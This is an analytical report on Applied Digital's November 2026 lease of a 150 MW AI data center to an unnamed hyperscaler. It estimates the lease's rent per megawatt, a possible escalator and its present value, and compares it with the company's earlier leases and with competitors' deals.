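# Applied Digital's $5.4 billion, 150 MW data center lease of November 2026

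## Applied Digital and the business of leasing AI data centers

Applied Digital Corporation is a company in Dallas, Texas, that builds data centers and leases them to companies running artificial intelligence (AI) on a large scale. On November 23, 2026, it announced its newest lease, for 150 megawatts (MW) of capacity, with a hyperscaler it did not name. Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run cloud computing and AI services from very large fleets of data centers. Faisal (2026), in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*, put the lease's value at about $5.4 billion over 18 years, or roughly $12.7 billion if the tenant stays for 33.

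Hyperscalers are Applied Digital's customers, but they also compete with it by building their own data centers. They rent because sites with enough electricity are hard to find. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Applied Digital argues that securing power and a grid connection ahead of demand is the main constraint on new AI capacity. The company secures land and power early, puts up a standard building of about 150 MW in what it says is 14 to 18 months, and collects rent for 15 years or more. It sometimes starts building before it has a tenant, as at its Polaris Forge 2 campus, where it broke ground in August 2025 and signed the lease in October.

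### Who supplies what

Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes an earlier lease, also for a 150 MW building, that gives a good idea of how the arrangement works, though its prices are redacted. The tenant is CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. A hyperscaler may have negotiated different terms, but the basic division of labor between landlord and tenant is probably much the same.

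The landlord is a subsidiary that Applied Digital set up for that one building, and the parent company guarantees its obligations. The landlord provides the building, electrical plant, backup power, cooling, and round-the-clock security and maintenance. It also repairs defects in the structure and equipment at its own expense. An outside firm tests the infrastructure before handover. The building has six data halls, and rent on each one starts when the landlord completes it.

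CoreWeave supplies all the chips, servers and network switches, along with the software that runs on them. *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in $7B AI Infrastructure Agreement with CoreWeave*, published by Applied Digital's law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, also describes CoreWeave as the party deploying the hardware. CoreWeave also generally contracts directly with telecom carriers and pays the taxes on its equipment.

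CoreWeave's rent pays for a building that is ready to run, but not for the electricity. Applied Digital arranges the supply, and CoreWeave reimburses it each month for the power the whole building uses, including the corridors and offices. CoreWeave can also take over the contract with the utility if the utility agrees.

Besides leasing data centers, Applied Digital charges tenants a fee to prepare the space for their equipment, which it calls fit-out services. This work has so far brought in more money than rent. Applied Digital (2026) reported in its July results that its AI data center business took in about $270.6 million for fit-out and $99.8 million in base rent in the year to May 31, 2026. The fit-out work cost the company $258.1 million, leaving a margin of under 5%. The two sources of revenue are best considered separately when assessing the company's growth, since only the rent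 recurs under the long leases.

### How the leases measure capacity and time

The "150 MW" in the November announcement is critical IT load, the power available to the tenant's computers, excluding cooling and other building systems. Leases in this business are for a quantity of critical IT load, and floor space hardly matters. In the CoreWeave lease, each hall has about 40,467 square feet and 25,000 kilowatts (kW), and the base rent is a monthly rate per kilowatt multiplied by 25,000, regardless of area.

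Grid-connected power is the total a campus can draw from the utility, and it is always larger than the critical IT load. Applied Digital (2026) announced its Polaris Forge 3 campus with 300 MW of critical IT load and about 430 MW of grid-connected power, a ratio of about 1.43. At that ratio, a 150 MW building would need a grid connection of around 215 MW.

Cooling explains only part of the difference. For Polaris Forge 2, the company projected a power usage effectiveness (a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use) of 1.18, according to the release reprinted in Fierce Network's *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*. At that ratio, 200 MW of computers at full load would need about 236 MW. The ratio is normally a yearly average, though, and a grid connection has to be large enough for the hottest afternoon. Some of the connection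 may also be for buildings that do not exist yet. When Applied Digital (2026) announced the 210 MW lease at its Delta Forge 2 campus in June, the grid-connected total for all its campuses rose by about 480 MW, from about 1,670 MW to about 2,150 MW.

The base term of a lease is the period the tenant has committed to, which is 18 years in the November lease and about 15 in the earlier ones. A renewal option lets the tenant extend the lease after that but doesn't oblige it to. CoreWeave has three five-year renewal options, which it must use for all six halls or none. The landlord can't require the tenant to renew, so the tenant's commitment under the new lease is $5.4 billion, and the $12.7 billion figure is a maximum.

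That smaller figure is contracted revenue, the sum of all payments due over the base term, with no discount for how far in the future they fall. Applied Digital has not yet earned it, but it is more than a forecast because the company's AI leases are take-or-pay, meaning the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the capacity.

An 18-year lease is worth more when the tenant is less likely to default. An investment-grade credit rating, which is BBB- or better from S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 or better from Moody's, indicates a low risk of default. Applied Digital describes its hyperscaler tenants as investment grade. CoreWeave is below investment grade, with a company rating of BB in a March 2026 filing by Applied Digital (2026). Both companies also call CoreWeave a "hyperscaler" in their marketing, so a count of Applied Digital's "hyperscale" tenants can include one that is not investment grade.

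### What 150 MW can hold

AI chips come in racks, cabinets of servers wired together to work as one machine. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of the Blackwell generation, holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kW. By a rough calculation, 150 MW could power about 1,150 of these racks, or 83,000 chips. If a tenth of the power goes to storage, network equipment and ordinary servers, which also need some, the number is closer to 75,000.

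The tenant will probably install denser racks than those, because Applied Digital expects to begin delivering the capacity in the first half of 2028, and Nvidia plans to be selling much denser racks by then. In March 2025, Nvidia said its Rubin Ultra rack would draw about 600 kW and hold 144 chips. On those figures, 150 MW is enough for 250 racks and 36,000 chips, less than half as many chips as before.

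This drop is mostly due to what counts as a chip. Each Blackwell chip is two pieces of silicon in one package, and each Rubin Ultra chip is four. The number of pieces in the building falls only from about 166,000 to 144,000, and each of the later pieces should do more work. The building's total computing power therefore rises even though it holds fewer chips.

The bigger change for the landlord is in the halls. A 25 MW hall would hold about 190 of the Blackwell racks but only about 42 of the later ones, so the same heat would come from far fewer racks. Floor space would no longer be scarce, but each rack would need liquid cooling and heavy electrical equipment with several times the old capacity. This assumes Nvidia hardware, and a hyperscaler that designs its own AI chips, as Google and Amazon do, could fill the same 150 MW quite differently.

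### From bitcoin hosting to AI campuses

Applied Digital dates its founding to 2021 and began in the cryptocurrency business. It was called Applied Blockchain until November 2022, according to the company profile in Intrinsic Alpha's *Applied Digital Corporation*. It mainly ran buildings with large power supplies where bitcoin miners could plug in their own machines, so the split between landlord and customer was already close to the one in its AI leases.

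The company still runs that business at two sites in North Dakota, 106 MW at Jamestown and 180 MW at Ellendale, for a single customer. Revenue was $154.4 million in the year to May 2026, up from $144.2 million the year before. Wes Cummins, the chairman and chief executive, says it has the highest return on assets of the company's businesses, and that the customer pays for capacity whatever the price of bitcoin, as long as it keeps mining. But the contract is much weaker than an AI lease. Its five-year term had about a year and a half left in mid-2026, and the customer can end it early by giving notice, subject to some conditions.

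For a while, Applied Digital also owned computers through its cloud business, which rented space in other firms' data centers, installed AI hardware there and sold customers access to it. In May 2026, the company combined that business with Ekso Bionics, a maker of robotic exoskeletons, to form a separate listed company called ChronoScale. Applied Digital kept about 96% of the shares and still includes ChronoScale's results in its accounts.

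The AI leasing business began in earnest at Ellendale, the same town as the larger mining site. The company signed its first two leases there with CoreWeave in May 2025, and the first 100 MW building began operating that October. Another 75 MW followed on June 30, 2026. IREN, TeraWulf, Cipher Digital and Core Scientific, which Applied Digital lists among its competitors, also moved into AI from bitcoin mining. Mining companies already had the sites and large power connections that AI developers wanted.

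### The leases before November 2026

By June 2026, Applied Digital had leased out 1,410 MW on five campuses, which it calls "AI factories". It names the northern campuses Polaris Forge and the southern ones Delta Forge. The capacities, terms and values below come from its 10-K.

| Campus | Tenant | Date | Critical IT load | Base term | Contracted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, Ellendale, North Dakota | CoreWeave | May 28 and August 28, 2025 | 400 MW | 15 years | about $11.0 billion |
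| Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, North Dakota | Investment-grade hyperscaler | October 2025 | 200 MW | 15 years | about $5.0 billion |
| Delta Forge 1, Boyce, Louisiana | A second investment-grade hyperscaler | April 2026 | 300 MW | 15 years | about $7.5 billion |
| Polaris Forge 3, North Dakota | Same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | May 20, 2026 | 300 MW | 15 years | about $7.5 billion |
| Delta Forge 2, a southern state | Same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | June 8, 2026 (announced) | 210 MW | 15 years | about $5.2 billion |
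| Total | | | 1,410 MW | | about $36.2 billion |

Some of the dates are approximate because the company's documents are inconsistent. The 10-K gives both October 20 and October 22 for Polaris Forge 2, and dates from April 20 to April 23 for the two leases at Delta Forge 1. It also includes Delta Forge 2 among the leases signed by May 31, while the July results list that lease as signed after the quarter ended. These discrepancies don't affect the totals.

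The CoreWeave row combines three leases. The first two cover 250 MW and about $7 billion, and the third added 150 MW and raised the total to about $11 billion, according to the release reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Applied Digital leases an additional 150MW to CoreWeave*. The third lease was therefore worth around $4 billion, for the same capacity as the November deal. Of the three leases, Applied Digital published the text of only the third.

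Applied Digital depends on only three tenants across its five campuses. When Applied Digital (2026) announced the Delta Forge 1 lease in April, it presented the new hyperscaler as diversifying its customer base. That hyperscaler then signed for two more campuses within seven weeks, and it now accounts for about $20.2 billion of the $36.2 billion, or 56%. CoreWeave accounts for another 30%. The tenant at Polaris Forge 2 has the smallest share, but it could grow considerably because it holds a right of first refusal on another 800 MW at that campus, meaning that Applied Digital must offer it the space before leasing to anyone else.

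Applied Digital often quotes a larger total of about $86 billion, which assumes that every tenant exercises every renewal option. Most of the leases have three five-year options, and Polaris Forge 2 has two. More than half of the $86 billion therefore depends on decisions that tenants don't have to make until around 2040.

Most of the $36.2 billion also depends on construction. At the end of July 2026, the company was operating 175 MW of the 1,410 MW it had leased, or about 12%. It had reported about 256 full-time employees at the end of May, and contractors do much of the remaining work. The November lease raises total leased capacity to 1,560 MW and, according to Faisal, takes contracted revenue past $41 billion.

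## What the November 2026 lease says and what it leaves out

Two journalists summarized Applied Digital's press release the day after it came out. Faisal wrote in English, and Stenlund (2026) wrote *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* in Swedish. Their accounts agree on the main terms.

The tenant has committed to 150 MW for 18 years, at a total rent of about $5.4 billion. Renewal options, probably three of five years each as in most of the earlier leases, could extend the lease to 33 years and raise the total to about $12.7 billion. The tenant would then pay more in the last 15 years (about $7.3 billion) than in the first 18.

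Applied Digital expects to start delivering the capacity in the first half of 2028. That fits its usual construction time of 14 to 18 months, because a building started on the day of the announcement would be ready between late January and late May 2028. But if the company hands over the data halls one at a time, as it does for CoreWeave, the last could come well after the first.

The delivery date depends on development milestones, utility arrangements and regulatory approvals. Stenlund describes the utility arrangements as securing the electricity supply, so Applied Digital may not have secured all the power yet. Both journalists present the conditions as caveats about timing. It is unclear whether the tenant could also leave if Applied Digital fails to meet them.

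According to Stenlund, Applied Digital also said the commercial terms were better than in its earlier leases, including higher pricing. The base term is three years longer, and Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Signs Its Biggest Lease Ever*, estimates that rent per megawatt is about 20% higher than in the earlier hyperscaler deals. Any other improvements are unknown. They could include faster yearly rent increases or stronger protection if the tenant leaves early, and either would matter a good deal over 18 years.

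### Is it the company's biggest lease?

Scott's headline is wrong by the company's own figures. The deals at Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 are worth about $7.5 billion each, though both cover twice the capacity of the new lease. If the tenants renew, Polaris Forge 3 would also be worth much more than the new lease, at $18.2 billion according to Applied Digital.

Applied Digital counts each campus deal as one lease. It called Delta Forge 2 its third lease with the same hyperscaler, after one at Delta Forge 1 and one at Polaris Forge 3. The headline might be defensible if each legal contract counts separately, though Scott doesn't make this argument. The company's 10-K lists two leases at Delta Forge 1, and the May announcement refers to "leases" at Polaris Forge 3. If each pair splits the money evenly, each of those contracts is worth about $3.75 billion, and the November lease would be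 the largest single contract.

The November lease has the longest base term of any of Applied Digital's AI leases, and apparently the highest rent per megawatt among the company's deals with hyperscalers.

Applied Digital gave the same $12.7 billion total for its Delta Forge 2 lease in June, so the figure is easy to misread. The Delta Forge 2 lease covers 210 MW and would last 30 years with renewals. The new lease covers 60 MW less and would last three years longer. The match appears to be a coincidence of rounding rather than a copying error, because the company's new overall total is large enough to include both leases.

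### Do the new company totals add up?

Applied Digital published new totals for all its leases with the announcement. The table compares these November totals, as Stenlund reports them, with the June totals plus the new lease. The sums are calculated from the company's published figures.

| Measure | June 2026 | New lease | Sum | Total reported in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue over base terms | about $36.2 billion | about $5.4 billion | $41.6 billion | over $41 billion |
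| Revenue with all renewals | about $86 billion | about $12.7 billion | $98.7 billion | close to $100 billion |
| Share of base-term revenue from investment-grade tenants | about 70% | 100% | 74% | about 75% |
| Critical IT load | 1,410 MW | 150 MW | 1,560 MW | more than 1,600 MW |
| Grid-connected power | about 2,150 MW | not disclosed | | 2,200 MW |

The revenue figures are consistent and roughly match the company's October 7 quarterly filing, which covers the period to August 31, before the lease. Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio*, reports that the filing showed $35.7 billion in minimum lease payments still to come. Adding the lease's $5.4 billion gives $41.1 billion. This is lower than the sum in the table partly because tenants had already paid some of their rent by August 31.

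The reported investment-grade share is slightly high. The unrounded figure is about 73.6%, and the company seems to round to the nearest five points. It reported 65% in May and 70% in June, when the unrounded figures were about 64.5% and 69.6%. CoreWeave's rent is no safer than before, and the investment-grade share rose only because Applied Digital added the new lease, which reduced CoreWeave's share of contracted revenue from about 30% to 26%.

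The leases total 1,560 MW, which rounds to 1.6 gigawatts (GW) but is not "more than" 1.6 GW, as the company stated. For that to be true, Applied Digital would need at least another 40 MW under lease. At the roughly $25 million per megawatt of the earlier hyperscaler leases, that would add about $1 billion in contracted revenue and bring the total to around $42.6 billion, which the company would probably have advertised as "over $42 billion". Loose rounding is more likely, and 1,560 MW is the better number to use.

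The grid-connected total rose by only about 50 MW, much less than a 150 MW building needs. The building's planned location may explain the difference.

### What Applied Digital has not published

The most important omissions are the tenant's name and the campus. The missing name was to be expected, since Applied Digital also withheld the names of its two earlier investment-grade tenants. The missing campus is more unusual, because the company named the campus in each of its April, May and June announcements, even when it gave the location only as "a northern state" or "a new southern state".

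The rent schedule is also missing. The $5.4 billion total averages $300 million a year, but the first year's rent could be considerably lower if the lease has an escalator, a fixed percentage by which the rent rises each year. The construction cost is unknown too, so it's unclear how much of the rent will be left after the company pays for the building. The company plans to cover that cost with equity and project financing, partly through its partnership with Macquarie Asset Management.

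Prior quotes a general warning from Applied Digital's annual report that tenants may in some circumstances be able to terminate their leases after significant construction delays. It is not public how long a delay would have to be under this lease, or what compensation either side would owe if it ended early.

Two other gaps affect how safe the $5.4 billion is. Applied Digital described the Delta Forge 2 lease as take-or-pay, but neither Faisal nor Stenlund uses that term for the November lease. It is probably take-or-pay, since Sirois (2026), in *I'm Treating Applied Digital Like a Long-Term Call Option*, reports that management aims for such contracts. It also isn't clear which company signed the lease. Large companies often rent property through subsidiaries, and an investment-grade rating protects the landlord only if the rated company signed the lease or guarantees it.

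Applied Digital made a filing with the SEC in the days after the announcement, but it doesn't appear to fill these gaps. Basis Desk's *Applied Digital Files SEC Update on 150 MW AI Factories* (2026), an AI-written news item, describes the filing as an investor presentation on Form 8-K, which companies use to report news between regular reports. The presentation covers the standard 150 MW building design, the 14 to 18 month construction time and the blockchain business. The standard design is consistent with the new tenant taking one whole building.

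The next quarterly report, which will cover the three months to November 30, may be more useful because the company's quarterly filings break down future minimum lease payments by year. If that breakdown includes the new lease, subtracting the August figures would give a rough idea of the rent in the early years, provided no other lease has changed much since then. The full contract might add little on price even if the company files it, since the company could redact the prices as it did in the CoreWeave lease.

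### Who is the tenant?

The tenant is almost certainly not CoreWeave, which is not investment grade. The new totals support this, because the investment-grade share rose to 75%. It would have fallen to about 61% if the November lease counted as below investment grade.

That leaves the tenant at Polaris Forge 2, the tenant that leased three other campuses (Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2), or a hyperscaler new to Applied Digital. Some weak evidence favors the three-campus tenant. Sirois, an Applied Digital shareholder, writes that the company's chief financial officer described that tenant as a "Tier 1" investment-grade hyperscaler, and Faisal reports almost the same description for the new tenant. But "tier one" is a common label for the largest cloud companies, and the tenant at Polaris Forge 2 may well qualify too.

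Sirois also reports that management expected rents on expansion leases to rise by "definitely north of 15%". An increase of around 20% would fit an existing tenant taking more space or, if rents have risen across the market, a new tenant just as well.

The company's past announcements don't settle the question either. In April, Applied Digital advertised the Delta Forge 1 tenant as new, and in May and June it pointed out that the same tenant had signed again. In November, according to Faisal, it described the customer only as a tier-one investment-grade hyperscaler. Prior says that a "separate" investment-grade hyperscaler leased Delta Forge 2, but gives no source. "Separate" could equally mean separate from the new tenant or from CoreWeave.

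The tenant's identity is unknown, and it affects how much Applied Digital depends on one customer. The tenant with three campuses accounted for 56% of contracted revenue before this lease. If that tenant signed this lease too, its share is now about 62%. If a new tenant signed it, that share has fallen to about 49%. If the tenant at Polaris Forge 2 signed it, the Polaris Forge 2 tenant's share has risen from 14% to about 25%.

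### Where will the building be?

Scott places the lease at Polaris Forge 1, which is probably a mistake. CoreWeave has leased all 400 MW there, and Scott describes it as the campus's sole tenant in the same article. A second tenant would need a building beyond the existing 400 MW, but Scott doesn't describe such an expansion or give a source for the location. Faisal and Stenlund don't name a campus. Unless Applied Digital confirms a site, the location is best treated as undisclosed.

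The company's grid-connected total is a weak clue. At the ratio planned for Polaris Forge 3, the new building would need about 215 MW of grid power, which would have raised the total from 2,150 MW to about 2,365 MW. The reported total is 2,200 MW. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even a true total of 2,250 MW would be only 100 MW higher than before, less than the tenant's computers alone could draw.

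One possible explanation is that the building will use power the company had already counted. The 210 MW lease at Delta Forge 2 should need only about 300 MW of the 480 MW added in June, leaving around 180 MW. With the 50 MW added since, that is about enough for another 150 MW building. The overall ratio of grid power to critical IT load fits this pattern, as it rose from 1.39 in May to 1.52 in June and fell back to 1.41 in November.

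On this reading, the new building would be at an existing campus, most likely Delta Forge 2. The timing would also fit, since Applied Digital expects that campus to begin operating in the first quarter of 2028. But this is a guess based on rounded totals. The June increase could include changes at other campuses, and the spare power might be meant for something else.

The company may also have changed what it measures. In June, it reported "gross grid-connected utility power", while Stenlund describes the November figure as total grid-connected peak power. The difference in wording could come from the translation, or the new figure could be the most power the leased buildings will draw, which would be less than the full capacity of their connections.

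A third possibility is that the building will be at a new campus whose power isn't in the total yet. In May, Applied Digital was marketing more than 1.7 GW of grid-connected power at new and existing locations, beyond what it had leased. Delivery depends partly on utility arrangements, so the company might be waiting to complete them before it counts the power.

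## How much rent the lease implies per megawatt

Applied Digital has not published the rent, so it has to be estimated from the published totals. The simplest estimate is $5.4 billion divided by 18 years and by 150 MW, or an average of $2.0 million per megawatt per year. Scott gets the same figure. It equals about $167 per kilowatt per month, the unit landlords usually use to quote data center rent.

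The natural comparison is the Delta Forge 2 lease from June 2026, because it was the company's previous lease and both buildings should open in the first half of 2028. Its announced terms work out to $1.65 million per megawatt a year. The new lease's average rent is 21% higher, or between 19% and 23% higher allowing for rounding in the published totals.

| Lease | Average rent per MW per year | Per kW per month | How much higher the new lease is |
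|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Polaris Forge 1 | $1.83 million | $153 | 9% |
| Polaris Forge 2, Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 | $1.67 million | $139 | 20% |
| Delta Forge 2 | $1.65 million | $138 | 21% |
| New lease | $2.00 million | $167 | |

These averages almost certainly leave out electricity. Under its lease with Applied Digital, CoreWeave pays for electricity as part of the "Additional Rent" it owes on top of base rent. Applied Digital's contracted revenue seems to count only base rent, since the figure roughly matches a schedule of future payments in the 10-K that excludes reimbursed operating costs.

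An escalator would complicate the comparison with the 15-year leases, though, because a longer lease would then have a higher average rent even with the same starting rent.

### Estimating an escalator from the two totals

Applied Digital has not disclosed an escalator for the new lease, but it published two totals, and together they give an estimate. Suppose rent starts at R and grows by the same rate g every year. The total over n years is then R × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g. Dividing the 33-year total by the 18-year total cancels R and leaves an equation with one unknown:

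12.7 / 5.4 = ((1 + g)^33 − 1) / ((1 + g)^18 − 1)

The solution is almost exactly 3.0%. Because both totals are rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion, g could be anywhere from about 2.85% to 3.15%. At 3%, the first year's rent would be about $231 million, or $1.54 million per megawatt, and the rent in year 18 would be about $381 million.

The same method gives an annual escalator of about 2.5% for Delta Forge 2, whose lease is worth $5.2 billion over 15 years and $12.7 billion over 30. It gives about 2.4% for Polaris Forge 3, based on the totals of $7.5 billion and $18.2 billion in Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus*. At 2.5%, Delta Forge 2's rent would start at about $1.38 million per megawatt, and the new lease's starting rent would be 11% higher. The new lease's longer term and steeper escalator would account for the rest of the 21% difference.

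All of this assumes that rent grows at a constant rate through the base term and the renewals, which the totals can't confirm. At Delta Forge 2, they show only that the 15 renewal years cost 44% more than the 15 base years. Rent that grows by 2.5% a year would produce that difference, but so would a flat rent of $347 million a year that rises to a flat $500 million a year after renewal.

### Checking the estimate against the company's filings

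The filings support a 3% annual escalator for CoreWeave. The *Leases* note in Applied Digital's annual report for the fiscal year ended May 31, 2025, lists the minimum payments due under the first two CoreWeave leases, which cover 250 MW. The payments rise 3.00% a year, from $372.1 million in fiscal 2028 to $383.3 million in fiscal 2029 and $394.8 million in fiscal 2030. These figures imply a starting rent of about $1.45 million per megawatt a year.

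Rents on the earlier hyperscaler leases, by contrast, appear not to rise between fiscal 2030 and 2031. In the 2026 10-K's schedule for all of its AI leases combined, Applied Digital expects $2,280.8 million in fiscal 2030 and $2,299.6 million in fiscal 2031, an increase of $18.7 million, or 0.8%. CoreWeave's escalator accounts for practically all of that increase. Three percent of $394.8 million is $11.8 million, and the third CoreWeave lease should add about $6.9 million if its price per megawatt is similar. If the hyperscalers' rents were also rising by about 2.5%, the total increase would have been more than $50 million.

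The amounts fit as well as the growth rate does. Excluding CoreWeave's share, rent from the hyperscalers would be about $1.65 billion in fiscal 2030. Their leases are worth $25.2 billion over 15 years, an average of $1.68 billion a year, so they would already be paying almost the full average in the second or third year. With a 2.5% escalator, they would pay about $1.45 billion then.

So the hyperscalers' rent is probably level or nearly level during the base term, and higher if they renew. This weakens the 2.5% estimate for Delta Forge 2 and the 11% comparison based on it. It also shows that getting a plausible rate from the two totals doesn't prove that a lease has an escalator.

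It is unclear whether the schedule includes Delta Forge 2. The note with the schedule describes leases signed up to May 20, which would exclude Delta Forge 2, but the $35.8 billion total is about $5 billion too high unless that lease is included. The schedule also leaves out "variable rent increases", so the hyperscalers could owe increases, such as those linked to inflation, that appear in neither the schedule nor contracted revenue.

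### Two possible rents for the new lease

The new lease could have a 3% escalator, like CoreWeave's, or level rent, like the earlier hyperscaler leases. Either fits the published totals, but rent in the early years would be much lower with the escalator.

| | Rent rises 3% a year | Rent is level for 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| First-year rent | $231 million | $300 million |
| First-year rent per MW | $1.54 million | $2.00 million |
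| First-year rent per kW per month | $128 | $167 |
| Rent in year 18 | $381 million | $300 million |
| Average per MW over the first 15 years | $1.91 million | $2.00 million |

If rent is level, the new tenant pays 21% more than the Delta Forge 2 tenant from the first year, and the longer term has no effect on the average. If rent rises by 3% a year, the new tenant starts about 7% below the $1.65 million that the Delta Forge 2 tenant appears to pay, and pays more from the fourth year. Over the first 15 years, the new rent would average about 15% more.

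The evidence for either level rent or a 3% escalator is thin. Level rent would be consistent with the company's other hyperscaler leases, and the new tenant may well be one of those hyperscalers. But rent in the renewal years would then have to be 62% higher than in the base years, compared with 43% or 44% at Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2. A 3% escalator would not require such a jump, and it could be one of the improved commercial terms that Applied Digital mentioned.

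The next quarterly filing may show whether the rent is level or rises each year, if its payment schedule includes this lease. The whole building should be open by fiscal 2030, when the lease would add about $300 million to the schedule if rent is level and about $238 million if it rises by 3% a year. That difference should be visible even if the timing of other leases changes slightly.

The new tenant's starting rent would be about 6% above the rent in the first two CoreWeave leases with a 3% escalator, and about 37% above it with level rent. A landlord would normally charge CoreWeave more because it is the riskier tenant, so the new tenant's higher rent suggests that rents have risen since CoreWeave signed in 2025.

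### What the rent is worth in present value

A dollar of rent in 2045 is worth much less than a dollar in 2028, so present value discounts each payment according to how far away it is. The table uses discount rates of 7%, the interest rate on the notes that an Applied Digital subsidiary sold in June 2026, and 10%, a little more than the 9.25% on the notes another subsidiary sold in November 2025.

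| | Total before discounting | Present value at 7% | Present value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-year base term, rent rising 3% a year | $5.4 billion | $2.86 billion | $2.29 billion |
| 18-year base term, level rent | $5.4 billion | $3.02 billion | $2.46 billion |
| 15 renewal years, rent rising 3% a year | $7.3 billion | $1.26 billion | $0.63 billion |
| 15 renewal years, level after one increase | $7.3 billion | $1.31 billion | $0.67 billion |

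These figures assume one rent payment at the end of each year, discounted to the day the lease starts. Monthly payments would be worth 3% to 5% more. Discounting to the signing in November 2026, about 18 months earlier, would lower the figures by 10% to 13%.

The base term is therefore worth a little over half its headline value when discounted at 7%, and well under half at 10% if rent rises over time. Level rent is worth more because more of the money arrives early.

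The $12.7 billion total is a poor guide to what the lease is worth, because discounting reduces the renewal rent much more than the rent from the initial term. The renewals make up 57% of the total, but only about 31% of the present value at a 7% discount rate and 22% at 10%. Each dollar of renewal rent is worth about 17 cents at 7% and 9 cents at 10%. These figures assume the tenant is certain to renew. At even odds, the renewals would add about $0.6 billion at 7% or $0.3 billion at 10%.

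Present value also allows a fairer comparison with Delta Forge 2 because it accounts for when the rent arrives. This comparison covers only the first 15 years of the new lease and assumes Delta Forge 2's rent is level. The new rent is worth 10% to 11% more per megawatt than Delta Forge 2's if it rises by 3% a year, and 21% more if it is level. The like-for-like increase is therefore probably between 10% and 21%, and Scott's figure of about 20% is right only if rent is level.

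### How it compares with other developers' leases

Three companies that started in bitcoin mining announced comparable leases in late 2025. Cipher Digital (then called Cipher Mining), TeraWulf and Hut 8 each published a total value, a base term and a critical IT load. The last column of the table shows the estimated first-year rent, assuming every lease has a 3% escalator.

| Developer and site | Announced | Critical IT load | Base term | Contracted revenue | Average per MW per year | First-year rent per MW at 3% |
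|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher Digital, Barber Lake, Texas | September 2025 | 168 MW | 10 years | $3.0 billion | $1.79 million | $1.56 million |
| TeraWulf joint venture, Abernathy, Texas | October 2025 | 168 MW | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $2.26 million | $1.55 million |
| Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | December 2025 | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.90 million | $1.54 million |
| Applied Digital, site not disclosed | November 2026 | 150 MW | 18 years | $5.4 billion | $2.00 million | $1.54 million |

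The averages range from $1.79 million to $2.26 million and rise with the length of the lease. With the same escalator, however, all four leases start at almost the same rent. The TeraWulf lease looks about 27% more expensive than Cipher's mainly because it runs for 25 years, which gives the increases more time to build up.

If the new lease has a 3% escalator, Applied Digital is charging about what its competitors charged a year earlier. Its previous hyperscaler leases would then have been cheaper than theirs, and part of the increase since June would have closed that gap. If the rent is level, the first 15 years are worth about 10% more per megawatt than Hut 8's lease on the same assumptions.

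The tenants differ, though. All three of the 2025 leases are with Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing, and Google guaranteed at least part of the rent. A lease signed directly by an investment-grade hyperscaler could be safer, depending on how much Google has promised to cover, and safer tenants can usually negotiate lower rent. TeraWulf's rent also reflects the market less well than the others because Fluidstack is its partner in the joint venture that owns the building.

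The leases also differ in who pays the running costs. Hut 8's lease is triple-net, so the tenant pays property taxes, insurance, maintenance and electricity on top of the rent. Cipher and TeraWulf also pass on electricity costs, but they appear to bear more of the other operating costs, so they keep less of each dollar of rent than Hut 8. Applied Digital's CoreWeave lease, which leaves repairs to the landlord, is somewhere in between.

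Electricity makes the biggest difference. At full load, 150 MW of computers with a power usage effectiveness of 1.18 would use about 1.55 million megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $78 million a year, or just over $0.5 million per megawatt. A lease that included power at that price would need an average rent of about $2.5 million per megawatt to leave the landlord with the same income.

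Contracts that include the computers bring in much more per megawatt. In November 2025, IREN, another former bitcoin miner, announced a five-year contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion for about 200 MW. That is $9.7 million per megawatt a year, nearly five times the average in Applied Digital's new lease. But IREN has to buy the Nvidia chips and pay for the electricity, and the chips may lose most of their value by the time the contract ends. The per-megawatt values that headlines often give for the two types of contract therefore aren't comparable.

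### Why a higher rent may not mean a higher profit

Roth Capital, an investment bank that covers Applied Digital, welcomed the higher rent. According to Scott, it said the rent per megawatt supported its long-held view, presumably that the company's rents would rise. It lowered its share price target at the same time, so the rent evidently didn't outweigh its other concerns.

Roth's reading of the rent is reasonable, since even the lower estimate of the like-for-like increase is about 10%. But the landlord's profit also depends on the building's cost, which is undisclosed. If construction has become 20% more expensive since June, a 20% higher rent leaves the yield on cost (a building's yearly net rent divided by what it cost to build) roughly unchanged. Scott reports that five days before the announcement, Wes Cummins was still describing the yields from Applied Digital's customers as "in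 the low double digits".

Applied Digital also pays some running costs out of the rent. In the year to May 2026, it collected $99.8 million in base rent at its first AI building and spent about $9.4 million on operating costs, insurance and property tax that the tenant did not reimburse. That left $90.4 million, or 91%. At the same margin, Applied Digital would keep about $1.8 million of the new building's average rent of $2.0 million per megawatt. The margin comes from one building in its first months of operation, so it may not be typical.

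The margin would also change over time if rent is level. If unreimbursed costs started at 9% of a level rent and grew 3% a year, they would reach about 15% of it by year 18. With a 3% escalator, rent would keep pace with costs and the margin would stay the same. Level rent has the higher present value, but it leaves the landlord more exposed to inflation.

The real price of a lease is lower than the rent suggests if the landlord also gives the tenant something of value. When CoreWeave signed its leases, Applied Digital granted it warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. They cover about 13.1 million shares at $7.19 and 8.4 million at $10.75. At the closing price of $12.22 on November 24, 2026, exercising them all would have yielded a gain of about $78 million, less than 1% of CoreWeave's $11 billion in rent. They were worth more when the share price was higher. It isn't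 known whether the new tenant received anything similar.

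## When the contracted revenue turns into income

Applied Digital will probably collect no rent under the new lease until 2028. Until then, the $5.4 billion will not appear in the company's revenue or assets. If rent starts hall by hall, as it does for CoreWeave, it will increase as each hall opens.

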